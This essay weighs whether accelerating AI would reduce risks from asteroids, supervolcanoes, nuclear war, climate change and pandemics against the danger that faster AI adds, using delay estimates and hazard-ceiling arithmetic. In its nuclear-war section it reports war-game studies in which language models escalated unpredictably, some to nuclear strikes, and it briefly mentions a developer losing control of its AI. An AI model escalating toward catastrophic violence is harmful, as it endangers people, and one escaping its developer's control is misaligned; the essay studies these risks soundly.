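At Open Philanthropy's rate, a true six-week delay would add about 1 in 5,000 to the risk of extinction from other causes. A delay of two and a half days would add about 1 in 90,000. Critics who said Anthropic had cost people six weeks of protection would therefore be exaggerating about seventeenfold, as would supporters who said it had held back dangerous AI for six weeks. The delay could still make AI safer than two and a half extra days alone would, because of the better security and the people who changed jobs.

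Some restrictions delay AI development by more than their nominal length. Amodei has proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to help develop later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimated the effects of both, and so did Gould and Bostock (2026) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence).

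| Restriction | What arrives later | Median or modelled delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks' delay in one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
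| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

A 14-day wait on every new model can add up to a month's delay over several generations. The delay stays this short because researchers keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse. The capability has to be named because the same wait delays some milestones about twice as long as others, as the table shows.

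Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their results are not an independent check on Lifland's. Lifland describes his figures for the longer wait as medians of wide distributions, and they assume that the rule covers every small improvement from January 2027. Despite these limits, the numbers are useful for judging how far current proposals would go. In September, Amodei had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would add about a third of one year.

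The baseline is also uncertain. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the winter on later stages of training anyway, which would have left little to delay. The commenter offered no evidence, and Amodei says the start had been due in November, but any announced delay or speed-up should be compared with what would have happened without it.

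### What competitors do

Suppose one company is on course to reach some capability in January 2030 and its closest rival in March. If the leader delays by six months and the rival carries on, the world gets the capability only two months later. In general, if the leader delays by *d* and the rival is *g* behind, the first arrival is delayed by the smaller of *d* and *g*.

The rival's two-month gap behind the leader also limits the effect of speeding the rival up. If the rival speeds up by six weeks, it still finishes second, and the date of the first arrival doesn't change. If it speeds up by three months, the first arrival comes one month earlier. When the leader finishes sooner, the first arrival moves by the full amount, but starting one part of the leader's work earlier may gain little. If starting pretraining six weeks late delays the finish by two or three days, there is no reason to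 assume that starting six weeks early would bring it forward by six weeks.

This arithmetic wrongly treats the companies as independent. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and algorithms. When a leader slows down or speeds up, its followers therefore do too. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

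A delay can also change who leads without changing much else. Downes's commentary *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) quotes a past statement by Anthropic that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is". If the new leader is less careful, a short delay could make matters worse.

### More options than faster and slower

Supporters of general acceleration can appeal to a simple model in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Large organizations use the newest technology for defence, and small groups, some of them malicious, get each technology *T* years later. If technology grows at a rate *g* a year, and *s* and *o* measure how much of it is useful for defence and for offence, then

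defence ÷ offence = (*s* ÷ *o*) × (1 + *g*)^*T*.

Faster growth increases *g*, which improves the ratio. As an illustration with invented numbers, if the lag is 20 years and *s* equals *o*, raising growth from 2% to 4% a year increases the ratio from 1.49 to 2.19.

AI may shrink this advantage by giving small groups immediate access to a fraction of the capabilities they would otherwise wait for. If that fraction is half, the same rise in growth lifts the ratio only from 1.20 to 1.37. If small groups get all of the capabilities immediately, faster growth doesn't help.

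The model also assumes that better technology defends against worse technology, which may not hold in biology. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) says that even a very capable protein predictor might not find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker one. The model also includes only small groups as attackers, so it leaves out the risk of a large developer losing control of its own AI, which is the main reason people want to slow AI development.

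At the other extreme, the AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. A general delay gives researchers more time but prolongs exposure to other dangers. McAleese roughly guessed that each year of delay would reduce existential risk from AI by one percentage point. He estimated that nature, war, climate change and natural pandemics together add only 0.003 points a year. But he thought that new technologies such as engineered pathogens might be about as dangerous this century as AI, and a delay that covered only AI would leave people to face them without AI's help.

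Governments could instead delay only the most capable systems. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would halt dangerous advances but let people keep using today's safe applications. One of the AI Futures Project's proposals would make companies use at least 70% of their compute to run models for outside customers. Vaccine researchers might then have more AI to work with than they would without the slowdown, although customers would not have to work on vaccines.

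This option gives up the protection that the next models would provide beyond what existing ones can. That loss is small if today's models can already help to design a vaccine but there are too few factories to make it. If stopping a pandemic requires superintelligence, the loss is as large as it would be under a general delay. People who want to go faster should therefore be able to name a protective task that current models can't do.

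### Changing the order of arrival

All these options raise the possibility of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones separately. Bostrom called this differential technological development. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues describe it as changing when technologies arrive relative to each other, so that one can reduce the risks of another. They cite low-emission energy as a precedent, since governments have promoted it ahead of dirtier alternatives. They suggest the same idea could guide research funding and regulation in synthetic biology and AI.

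Suppose an easy way to make dangerous pathogens would arrive in 2030 and a good defence in 2033, leaving people without a defence for three years. If all research speeds up and both arrive a year sooner, the gap is still three years, but it falls to two if only the defence arrives a year sooner. Speeding up all research works better against dangers that already exist, such as natural pandemics, because the defence arrives sooner and the danger is already here.

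The usual objection is that nobody can separate protective AI from AI in general. A model that understands viruses well enough to help design a vaccine may also help someone design a virus. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) notes that the same data, algorithms and compute can serve civilian and military purposes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of tools that find software flaws, which are as useful to attackers as to defenders. Even AI safety research is hard to tell apart from capabilities research. The AI Futures Project expects most projects to mix the two, so it would require companies to publish their safety work, reasoning that they won't spend much on advances they have to share with competitors.

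The objection applies most strongly to funding a more powerful general model as biodefence. It is weaker once the model exists, because the developer can then decide who uses it and for what. A company could, for example, give vaccine laboratories access months before anyone else. But a head start helps only if defenders can act on it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that operators of power grids and similar systems sometimes leave known flaws unrepaired for years, and that cures take longer to develop than the pathogens they are meant to stop. It recommends spreading technologies that favour defenders and restricting those that could help attackers cause a catastrophe.

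Protection is easiest to separate from added risk when it depends on things an attacker has little use for, such as air filters, stockpiles of masks and spare vaccine factories. A government can pay for these without making any AI model more capable.

### Spending directly on protection

Any proposal to speed up AI to reduce pandemic risk must therefore be compared with direct spending. If the hazard rate is 1 in 1,000 a year and AI would halve it, as before, getting the AI one year sooner would lower the total risk by 1 in 2,000. A programme of filters and factories that cut the hazard by just 5% for ten years would lower it by the same amount (0.05 × 10 × 1 in 1,000), with no added risk from AI.

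Whether the programme is better value depends on its price and on whether it achieves the 5%. The answer could also differ by danger, because masks offer no protection against an asteroid. If the same budget could pay for either option, the analyst should compare how much risk each removes per dollar, subtracting the risk that faster AI adds from the risk it removes.

Governments can also do both, but the combined benefit is less than the sum of the two. If direct spending had already cut the hazard by 40%, getting AI a year sooner would prevent only 60% as much risk as it would have without that spending, while the danger from AI would be no smaller. McAleese similarly argues that reducing other existential risks through research would make it safer for humanity to wait for AI.

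## Asteroids, volcanoes, nuclear war and climate change: how much risk there is to remove

Getting AI sooner adds protection only for the years gained, so every claimed benefit of acceleration has a ceiling:

largest possible saving = *h* × *T* × *r*,

where *h* is the hazard rate, *T* is the number of years of protection gained, and *r* is the share of the hazard that the protection removes. (If the hazard changes over time, the analyst adds up the years one by one.)

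The rule is most useful when nobody knows *r*. Setting *r* to 1 assumes that AI removes the danger completely, so people who disagree about what AI can do can still agree on the maximum reduction in risk. If that maximum is smaller than the risk that faster development adds, they don't need to estimate *r*, because the reduction can't offset the added risk.

*T* is the number of extra years of working protection, which may be fewer than the number of years by which AI arrives early. If the protection depends on a rocket launch that AI can't bring forward, *T* is zero. *h* is the hazard that remains after existing efforts to reduce it, which are already extensive for asteroids.

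### How often asteroids hit

In 2013 an object about 20 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk with the energy of about 500 kilotons of TNT. In 1908 an object about 50 metres across flattened 2,150 square kilometres of forest near Tunguska in Siberia. An asteroid 140 metres or more across can devastate a region, and Astronomy (2025) gives one kilometre as the threshold for a global catastrophe.

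Small impacts are the most common, but astronomers are unsure how often they happen. According to *A Near-Earth Object Model Calibrated to Earth Impactors* (2025), estimates for 10-metre objects range from one every two or three years to one every 20 to 40 years.

*Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the chance of an asteroid over 140 metres hitting the Earth is about 9 in 100,000 per year, or one impact every 11,000 years. The study simulated the orbits of five million near-Earth objects, generated from a model of the real population, over 150 years. Three hit the Earth, a rate of 4 in a billion per object per year, which the study multiplied by an estimated 22,800 real objects. The result is uncertain because it rests on only three impacts. Two would have given 6 in 100,000, and four would have given 12 in 100,000.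 The paper also lists two other recent estimates, both 4 in 100,000, so the true figure may be less than half the study's estimate.

Many of these impacts would be far from global catastrophes. Nugent and colleagues note that an asteroid of 140 to 200 metres might fall in the ocean and kill nobody. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an impact by an asteroid of 1 to 10 kilometres at about 1 in 6,000 per century, and by a larger one, the kind that probably killed the dinosaurs, at about 1 in 1.5 million per century.

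### Finding them and pushing them aside

In 1998, when Congress ordered NASA to search for asteroids over a kilometre across, astronomers knew of about 20% of them. By August 2025 they had found 874, or about 95%, and estimated that about 50 remained, according to NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025). They had also found 11,373 asteroids over 140 metres, or about 45%, and estimated that 14,000 remained. Other estimates put the share found nearer 40%. Congress had told NASA to find 90% of the asteroids over 140 metres by 2020.

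Nearly every asteroid that astronomers find turns out to be harmless, and NASA knows of none over 140 metres with a significant chance of hitting the Earth in the next hundred years. Ruling out an asteroid lowers the estimated risk of an impact, so almost all the risk left for AI to remove comes from asteroids nobody has found.

If one of those turned out to be on course for Earth, someone would have to deflect it. In 2022 NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres across that orbits a larger one. The crash changed Dimorphos's speed by 2.6 millimetres a second and its orbital period by 33 minutes. The European probe Hera has since reached Dimorphos, and ESA's *Hera's asteroid shows its crater face* reports that DART turned an entire side of the asteroid into a flattened crater.

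A change of 2.6 millimetres a second is enough to prevent an impact only if it is made years ahead. Changing an asteroid's speed also changes how long its orbit takes, so over many years its position shifts by roughly three times the change in speed multiplied by the elapsed time. For a push like DART's, that is about 2,500 kilometres after ten years. The Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometres. One such spacecraft, ten years ahead, would save the Earth from an asteroid heading for its edge, but an asteroid heading for the centre would require a harder push, several spacecraft, or about 26 years' lead time.

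The Washington Times (2026) reported in February, after a talk by NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, that humanity currently has no way to deflect an asteroid. DART proved that a spacecraft can deflect one, but no such spacecraft is ready now, so someone would have to build and launch another.

### Searches already under way

The baseline for asteroid risk should include the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which became fully operational in late June 2026. By September it had discovered at least 35,000 asteroids, 47 of them near-Earth, according to Supercluster's *The Vera Rubin Observatory Might Accidentally Save the World*. The observatory expects its ten-year survey to find nearly 90,000 more near-Earth objects and to raise the share of those over 140 metres that are known to around 70%. *Predictions of the LSST Solar System Yield* (2025) simulated the survey and found a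 similar figure, 72%.

NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will look for asteroids in infrared light, is due to launch in September 2027 and is meant to reach the 90% goal after 10 to 12 years of operation, in the late 2030s at the earliest. A lack of funds has held the search back. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) says that it forced NASA to replan the mission, which moved the projected launch from 2026 to 2028 (since brought forward to 2027) and raised the cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion.

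A survey can find most asteroids before they hit the Earth but still find some too late to deflect them. *Assessing the Vera Rubin Observatory's Ability to Discover Asteroid Impactors* (Cheng, Scolnic and colleagues, 2026) simulated 17,424 asteroids on course to hit the Earth during Rubin's ten-year survey. Rubin found 80% of those over 140 metres before impact, half of those between 50 and 140 metres, and about a tenth of those between 10 and 20 metres. It found only 39% of the largest group more than a year before impact. The median warning for the 50-to-140-metre group was 106 days. In 106 days, a push like the one from NASA's DART spacecraft would move an asteroid the size of Dimorphos by less than 100 kilometres, even if the spacecraft were already at the asteroid when it was discovered.

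These warning times are somewhat pessimistic, because if a simulated asteroid strikes in the survey's second year, Rubin can't detect it more than two years ahead. Real impacts are so rare that the next one will probably come long after the survey has ended.

### What AI has added so far

AI already helps astronomers sort through their images. An asteroid passing close to the Earth leaves a streak in a long exposure, but so do satellites and image defects. At the Zwicky Transient Facility, a sky survey in California, more than 99.9% of the raw detections are false. Software discards most of them, and people then look through up to a few thousand candidates a night. In *Deep Learning to Improve the Discovery of Near-Earth Asteroids*, Irureta-Goyena, Helou and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network, partly on about 20,000 artificial streaks, to find asteroid streaks directly. It found 80%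 of 317 streaks that people had already identified, plus another 697 that people had missed and confirmed afterward.

That is an impressive gain, though a streak may not be a new asteroid. Most objects that leave streaks are small and passing close to Earth, the kind least likely to cause a catastrophe.

Another bottleneck comes after detection, when surveys post possible near-Earth objects on a public list for other telescopes to check. In 2024 they posted about 6,000, of which only about 55% were real. In *Improving the discovery of near-Earth objects with machine-learning methods* (2025), Vereš, Cloete and colleagues combined simple filters with a learned classifier and removed more than 80% of the false candidates, so telescopes would waste far less time on them. The method also removed 5.5% of the first sightings of real objects, but later observations would recover most of those, for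 a net loss of about 1%.

Better software could help Rubin too. Cheng and colleagues found that Rubin missed medium and large impactors mainly because it didn't photograph them often enough for its software to link the sightings into an orbit. The software needs two sightings a night on three nights within 15 days. A program called THOR can work without the nightly pairs by testing possible orbits against millions of points of light. B612 Foundation's *Asteroid Institute and Google Cloud Identify 27,500 New Asteroids* reports that THOR found these asteroids in old images. Only a little over 100 of them were near-Earth. THOR is a conventional algorithm that needs a lot of computing power but doesn't need a more advanced AI model.

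AI finds more asteroids in each telescope's images, but it can't find one that no telescope has photographed. The slowest steps are building telescopes and preparing spacecraft. A superintelligence might speed those up too, and the ceiling already includes that possible benefit.

### The ceiling for five years

If the chance of an impact by an asteroid over 140 metres is 9 in 100,000 a year, the chance over five years is about 1 in 2,200. Astronomers have found about 45% of these asteroids and ruled out an impact from them, which lowers the chance to 1 in 4,000. Once Rubin has raised the known share to 70%, the chance will be about 1 in 7,300. The lower estimate of 4 in 100,000 a year would more than halve each of these chances.

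That is the most a five-year acceleration could achieve against asteroids that might destroy a city or a region. For a global catastrophe, only asteroids over about a kilometre matter. Ord's frequency is 1 in 600,000 a year and about 5.4% of them are undiscovered, so the ceiling is

1/600,000 × 0.054 × 5 ≈ 1 in 2.2 million.

Comets from the outer solar system would add some risk, since they can arrive with little warning, but they hit much less often than asteroids. If faster AI development raised the chance of an equally bad AI catastrophe by even one in a million, the added risk would be about twice the impact risk that AI could remove. Asteroids are a popular example of what AI might protect humanity from, but they are close to the weakest example.

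### Supervolcanoes

Volcanoes are more dangerous than asteroids. In a 2022 comment in *Nature*, Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani reported that eruptions of magnitude 7, the size of Tambora in 1815, happen about once every 625 years. Tambora cooled the world enough to ruin harvests in Europe and North America the following summer. Super-eruptions, of magnitude 8 and above, happen about once every 14,300 years. In 2018, Jonathan Rougier and colleagues estimated the interval at 17,000 years, with a range from 5,200 to 48,000.

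The five-year ceiling for a super-eruption is about 1 in 2,900, more than seven hundred times the ceiling for large asteroids. But nobody has a proven way to prevent an eruption, so *r* may be close to zero. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory once sketched a plan to cool the magma under Yellowstone by pumping water through the surrounding rock, but the cooling would have taken thousands of years. AI could plausibly improve forecasts and help people grow food in a cold, dark year. That would reduce the number of deaths, though how much would depend heavily on stockpiles and farms. Also, not every super-eruption would kill a tenth of humanity. People survived the eruption of Toba, in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago.

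### Nuclear war

Nuclear war carries much more risk that could be removed, but AI might add to it. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a 2022 forecasting tournament in which nuclear experts gave a median chance of 8% that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Superforecasters, people who had done extremely well in earlier forecasting contests, gave 4%. Spread evenly over the 78 years, these are annual hazard rates of about 1 in 940 and 1 in 1,900. The five-year ceilings are 1 in 190 and 1 in 380, thousands of times higher than for large asteroids.

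AI might lower the risk of nuclear war by making inspections easier. Programs that compare satellite images can help inspectors notice a new missile silo, and the same methods can pick out the few important minutes from months of security video at a nuclear plant. Better analysis of radar and satellite data could also catch false alarms. In 1983, sunlight on clouds caused a Soviet satellite system to report five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be false. In a crisis, AI could also help leaders find a way out that neither side had thought of.

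Inspectors need a treaty to verify, which weakens the case that AI could lower nuclear risk by helping them. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 for reasons other than a shortage of people to look at satellite images.

Better warning systems can also backfire if people trust them too much. As an invented example, suppose a country's system gives a false alarm once every ten years, and its leaders would launch in response to 1% of false alarms. The chance of an accidental war is then 1 in 1,000 a year. If AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, but leaders trust the improved system enough to launch on 20% of them, the chance doubles to 1 in 500. Measuring a system's accuracy is therefore not enough to tell whether it lowers the risk of war, because the risk also depends on how leaders respond to alarms.

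The other main worry is that AI could help a country find its enemy's hidden nuclear weapons. A country whose submarines and mobile missiles are safe can wait before responding to an attack. If its enemy can find them, it has a reason to launch early or to build more. After holding workshops with nuclear and AI experts, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the research organization RAND concluded in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) that what a country believes about its enemy's AI may matter as much as what the AI can do. A country could adopt a more dangerous nuclear posture because it fears a tracking system that doesn't actually work.

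Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) that a race for AI could make armed conflict between great powers more likely. They mention that AI could also help people deal with existential risks, but they examine only the ways it could increase those risks and do not estimate the net effect.

Most of the experiments are war games between language models. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models play the leaders of imaginary countries, and all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, occasionally to nuclear strikes. In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three newer models against each other in 21 simulated crises, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of them. These results are good reasons not to let such models decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but they are much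 weaker evidence about the chance of a real war, in which AI would probably be one adviser among many. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The evidence consists of a few historical near misses, expert workshops and simulated games, and none of it establishes the value of *r*, or even its sign. If AI cut the superforecasters' hazard by a tenth, getting it five years sooner would remove a risk of 1 in 3,800, but it would add the same risk if AI raised the hazard by a tenth. Counting only the reduction is the reverse of the mistake that Rascoff and Revesz found among critics of regulation.

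### Climate change

Climate change fits the formula less neatly, because it is a growing harm more than an event that may or may not happen in a given year. But warming rises fairly steadily with the total carbon dioxide emitted. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's best estimate is about 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, so the ceiling can be expressed in degrees of warming.

The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that the electricity used by data centres causes about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year. It expected about 300 million in 2035, or 500 million if AI grows very fast. It also estimated that widespread use of existing AI applications, for example to run factories and buildings more efficiently, could cut emissions by about 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, roughly 5% of the energy sector's total. *Green and Intelligent* (2025),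 by Nicholas Stern, Mattia Romani and colleagues, estimated larger cuts of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 from electricity, transport and food, and extra emissions from AI of 0.4 to 1.6 billion.

In both comparisons, the central estimates put the possible savings at several times the emissions. But the emissions come from data centres that companies are already running or building, while the savings depend on people adopting the tools and not spending the money they save on using more energy. The IEA itself warned that nothing currently guarantees the adoption. *The AI Climate Hoax* (2026), a report by the energy analyst Ketan Joshi for environmental groups, checked 154 claims about AI's climate benefits and found that only 26% cited academic research and 36% cited no evidence. Most of the claims concerned older and smaller kinds of machine learning, and the report found no case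 in which chatbots and similar systems had verifiably cut emissions by a substantial amount.

Even if the savings are real, the IEA's 1.4 billion tonnes a year falls to 1.1 billion after subtracting 0.3 billion for data centres. Five extra years of that would avoid 5.5 billion tonnes of emissions, or about 0.0025°C of warming. The most favourable combination of Stern and Romani's figures gives about 0.01°C. If AI ended all fossil fuel emissions, about 38 billion tonnes a year, as soon as it arrived, five extra years would avoid nearly 0.09°C. That would save many lives, but it would hardly change the chance that warming ends civilization.

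The IEA's estimate also covers applications that already exist. A government that wanted those savings sooner could help factories and grid operators install these applications without anyone training a more powerful model.

### The estimates side by side

Ord's figures, the best known in this field, are one author's judgement, from 2020, of the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years, though people often quote them as if they were measurements. He warned that any of them could easily be wrong by a factor of three. In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he said he thought the risk from climate change had fallen since 2020 and the risk from nuclear war had risen. John Halstead's *Climate Change and Longtermism* (2022) put the existential risk from climate change at around 1 in 100,000, a hundred times lower than Ord's figure. For comparison, Ord gave 1 in 30 for engineered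 pandemics and 1 in 10 for AI.

Most of the other estimates in the table include events less severe than those Ord counted, so they should be higher than his. The ceilings assume that AI removes the whole hazard for five years.

| Event | Ord's earlier judgement (2020): existential catastrophe in 100 years | Other estimate: source and date | Hazard per year | Five-year ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
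| Impact of any asteroid over 140 m, including those already found | 1 in 1,000,000 for all asteroids and comets | Nugent and colleagues, 2025 | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 2,200 |
| Impact of an undiscovered asteroid of 1–10 km | Included above | Ord's impact frequency, 2020, with NASA's counts, 2025 | 1 in 11 million | 1 in 2.2 million |
| Magnitude 7 eruption | None | Cassidy and Mani, 2022 | 1 in 625 | 1 in 125 |
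| Super-eruption | 1 in 10,000 | Cassidy and Mani, 2022 | 1 in 14,300 | 1 in 2,900 |
| Nuclear war that kills over a tenth of humanity | 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war | Karger and colleagues, 2023: superforecasters | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 380 |
| Nuclear war that kills over a tenth of humanity | 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war | Karger and colleagues, 2023: nuclear experts | 1 in 940 | 1 in 190 |
| Existential catastrophe from climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Halstead, 2022: about 1 in 100,000 in total | Not a yearly rate | About 0.09°C of warming avoided |

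## Pandemics: AI as protection and as a source of danger

AI could help people stop pandemics, but it could also make them more common, which it can't do with asteroid impacts. How these two effects compare depends on how an outbreak starts. A natural outbreak starts when a pathogen, usually one carried by animals, begins to spread among people. An accidental outbreak starts with a mistake in a laboratory or vaccine trial, and a deliberate one starts with an attack.

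### How likely each kind of outbreak is

*Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, by Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, simulates 100,000 versions of the coming year to estimate the natural risk. In the simulations, respiratory epidemics killed an average of 2.5 million people a year, though most years had very few such deaths. Outbreaks with more than 50 million deaths made up 1.4% of the simulated events but caused 68% of the deaths. A technology that worked well in ordinary outbreaks but failed in the worst ones would therefore fail to prevent most of the harm.

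Madhav and colleagues put the chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 at 2–3% a year. This fits their other figures only if COVID-19 killed roughly 21 to 35 million people, at least three times the 6.5 million deaths countries had reported by the end of 2022. The gap is plausible, because the World Health Organization estimated 14.8 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone. Airfinity, a health analytics company, put the chance of such a pandemic at a similar level, 27.5% over ten years, or about 3.2% a year.

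Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, used the historical record instead. They collected 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945 and, for the 182 with a known duration and death toll, calculated the intensity, meaning deaths per year as a share of the world's population. Their original paper, which the journal corrected in 2023, estimated that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza now happens about once in 400 years. That pandemic killed about 1.7% of humanity over three years, equivalent to roughly 140 million people today. In the simulations, the chance of that many deaths was about 1 in 270 a year, which is reasonably close for such different methods.

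Estimates for accidents and attacks rest on judgement. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, conducted for the Forecasting Research Institute. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a later survey of 77 people. Both surveys asked about "human-caused" outbreaks, a category that combines accidents with attacks, so neither gives separate probabilities for the two.

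| Kind of outbreak | Death toll | Chance per year | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, respiratory | Over 80,000 | 6.8% | Madhav and colleagues |
| Natural, respiratory | At least 10 million | 4.2% | Madhav and colleagues |
| Natural, respiratory | At least 100 million | 0.6% | Madhav and colleagues |
| Natural, as intense as 1918 | About 140 million today, if it lasted three years | 0.25% | Marani and colleagues |
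| Accidental or deliberate | Over 100,000 | 0.3% in 2028 | Williams and colleagues: median expert |
| Accidental or deliberate | At least 100,000, or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% in 2028, later revised to 0.2% | Parry and colleagues: median forecaster |

The forecasts behind the last row vary widely. A quarter of Parry and colleagues' forecasters initially gave 0.005% or less, and another quarter gave 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. Historical cases don't narrow this range much. Many researchers suspect that the 1977 influenza pandemic, which killed about 700,000 people, began with a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. Terrorists have also tried to use biological weapons. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) cites the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the American anthrax letters of 2001, but the letters killed only five people.

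None of these figures reaches a tenth of humanity, the threshold for a global catastrophe. If the historical pattern continued that far, a natural pandemic of that size would have about a 1 in 1,400 chance of occurring each year. Extending the simulations' steeper decline gives about 1 in 20,000. By the ceiling rule, five years of perfect protection would remove a risk of between 1 in 280 and 1 in 4,000. Both extrapolations go well beyond the data, and nobody knows whether governments would respond much better than usual or collapse in a pandemic that large.

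Natural outbreaks that kill around 100,000 people are about twenty times as likely as human-caused ones, according to these estimates. But Ord estimated that engineered pandemics have a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, compared with 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics. AI could therefore prevent many deaths from ordinary pandemics and still raise the chance of extinction.

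### How little of the COVID-19 vaccine's delay was design

A Chinese team published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on the design of their vaccine two days later. American regulators authorized it on 18 December.

| Stage of the Moderna vaccine | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 11–13 January | 2 |
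| Making the first doses and preparing a trial | 13 January–16 March | 63 |
| Early human trials | 16 March–27 July | 133 |
| Large trial, up to the first results | 27 July–16 November | 112 |
| Further data and authorization | 16 November–18 December | 32 |

Designing the vaccine took 2 of the 342 days, so an AI system that designed the same vaccine instantly would have brought it forward by only two days, to 16 December.

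The two days understate the work involved, because researchers had spent years on related coronaviruses and already knew how to hold the virus's spike protein in the right shape. For an unfamiliar kind of virus, AI might replace some of those years of research. Design can take much longer when the biology is hard, as with HIV, which still has no vaccine after four decades of research.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations wants to cut the time it takes to develop a new vaccine to 100 days, less than a third of the time COVID-19 vaccines took, according to LIMSWiki. Moderna took 65 days to get from the virus's genome to its first trial volunteer, so most of the time saved would have to come from trials.

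### What AI can speed up at each stage

Early detection matters because outbreaks grow fast. If cases double every three days, a week's delay means about five times as many cases (2^(7/3) ≈ 5). In 2025, Hongru Du and colleagues reported that a language model could forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in American states one to three weeks ahead, more accurately than earlier models. But their model used reports about a disease that doctors already knew. Someone has to detect a new disease first, for instance by testing sewage. AI can search the resulting genetic sequences quickly, but only from places where people collect samples.

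Scientists can now identify a new virus within days, so political delays may last longer than the scientific work. Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai had the COVID-19 genome by 5 January 2020 but published it six days later. The Chinese authorities had told laboratories not to release such information. Better AI would not have shortened that delay, which was three times as long as Moderna took to design its vaccine.

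The best results are in vaccine and drug design. Kyle Swanson and colleagues (2025) had a team of AI agents design 92 nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against COVID-19 variants. In laboratory tests, two bound better to recent variants while still binding strongly to the original virus. Anthropic says its model Mythos 5, with only high-level human input, built a biology model that outperformed a model 100 times its size published in *Science*.

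AI may also spread scarce expertise. In an exercise described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, five biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably distinguish the two specialists' plans from the three generalists' plans. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. However, no team worked without AI for comparison, and nobody tested the plans on plants.

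A well-designed drug still has to go through trials. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose a target for a lung-disease drug, rentosertib, and to design the molecule. Human testing began in 2021, and the results of a trial with 71 patients came out in 2025. They were encouraging, but the trial was too small to show whether the drug works.

AI can help to recruit volunteers. In a randomized trial, Ozan Unlu and colleagues (2025) compared AI-assisted and manual screening of medical records for a heart-failure study. The AI-assisted group enrolled 35 patients and the manual group 19. But a vaccine trial also has to wait for people to fall ill:

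waiting time = cases needed ÷ (volunteers × rate of infection).

Moderna enrolled about 30,000 volunteers in its COVID-19 vaccine trial and based its first results on 95 cases. AI can help researchers find more volunteers or choose places where the disease is spreading, but it can't make the disease spread faster. Deliberately infecting volunteers could be quicker, but whether to allow that is an ethical question.

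In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, working with an automated laboratory, had cut the cost of making a test protein by 40%. That was a laboratory process, and a vaccine maker also needs factories, raw materials, glass vials and inspectors. AI can improve the production process before an outbreak, but a company with no spare factory when the outbreak starts will still have to build one.

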